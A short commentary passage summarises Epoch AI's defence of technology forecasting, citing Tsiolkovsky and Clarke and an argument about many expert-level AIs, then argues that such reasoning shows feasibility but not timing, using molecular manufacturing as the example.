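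Epoch AI cites past successes to answer the objection that forecasting technology is too speculative. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years ahead. Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases and that failed forecasts might look much worse. It answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by saying that one can model a billion AIs that merely match human experts. If those could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too.

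That reasoning can show that a technology is within reach, but it is much less help in predicting when it will arrive. Tsiolkovsky's equation gave the speed a rocket could reach, but it could not be used to predict how many engines would fail during development. Drug developers know roughly how many trials they will need and how long each will take. Nobody has a comparable schedule for molecule-by-molecule manufacturing, and an estimate would have to include a guess at how many prototypes will fail before one works.
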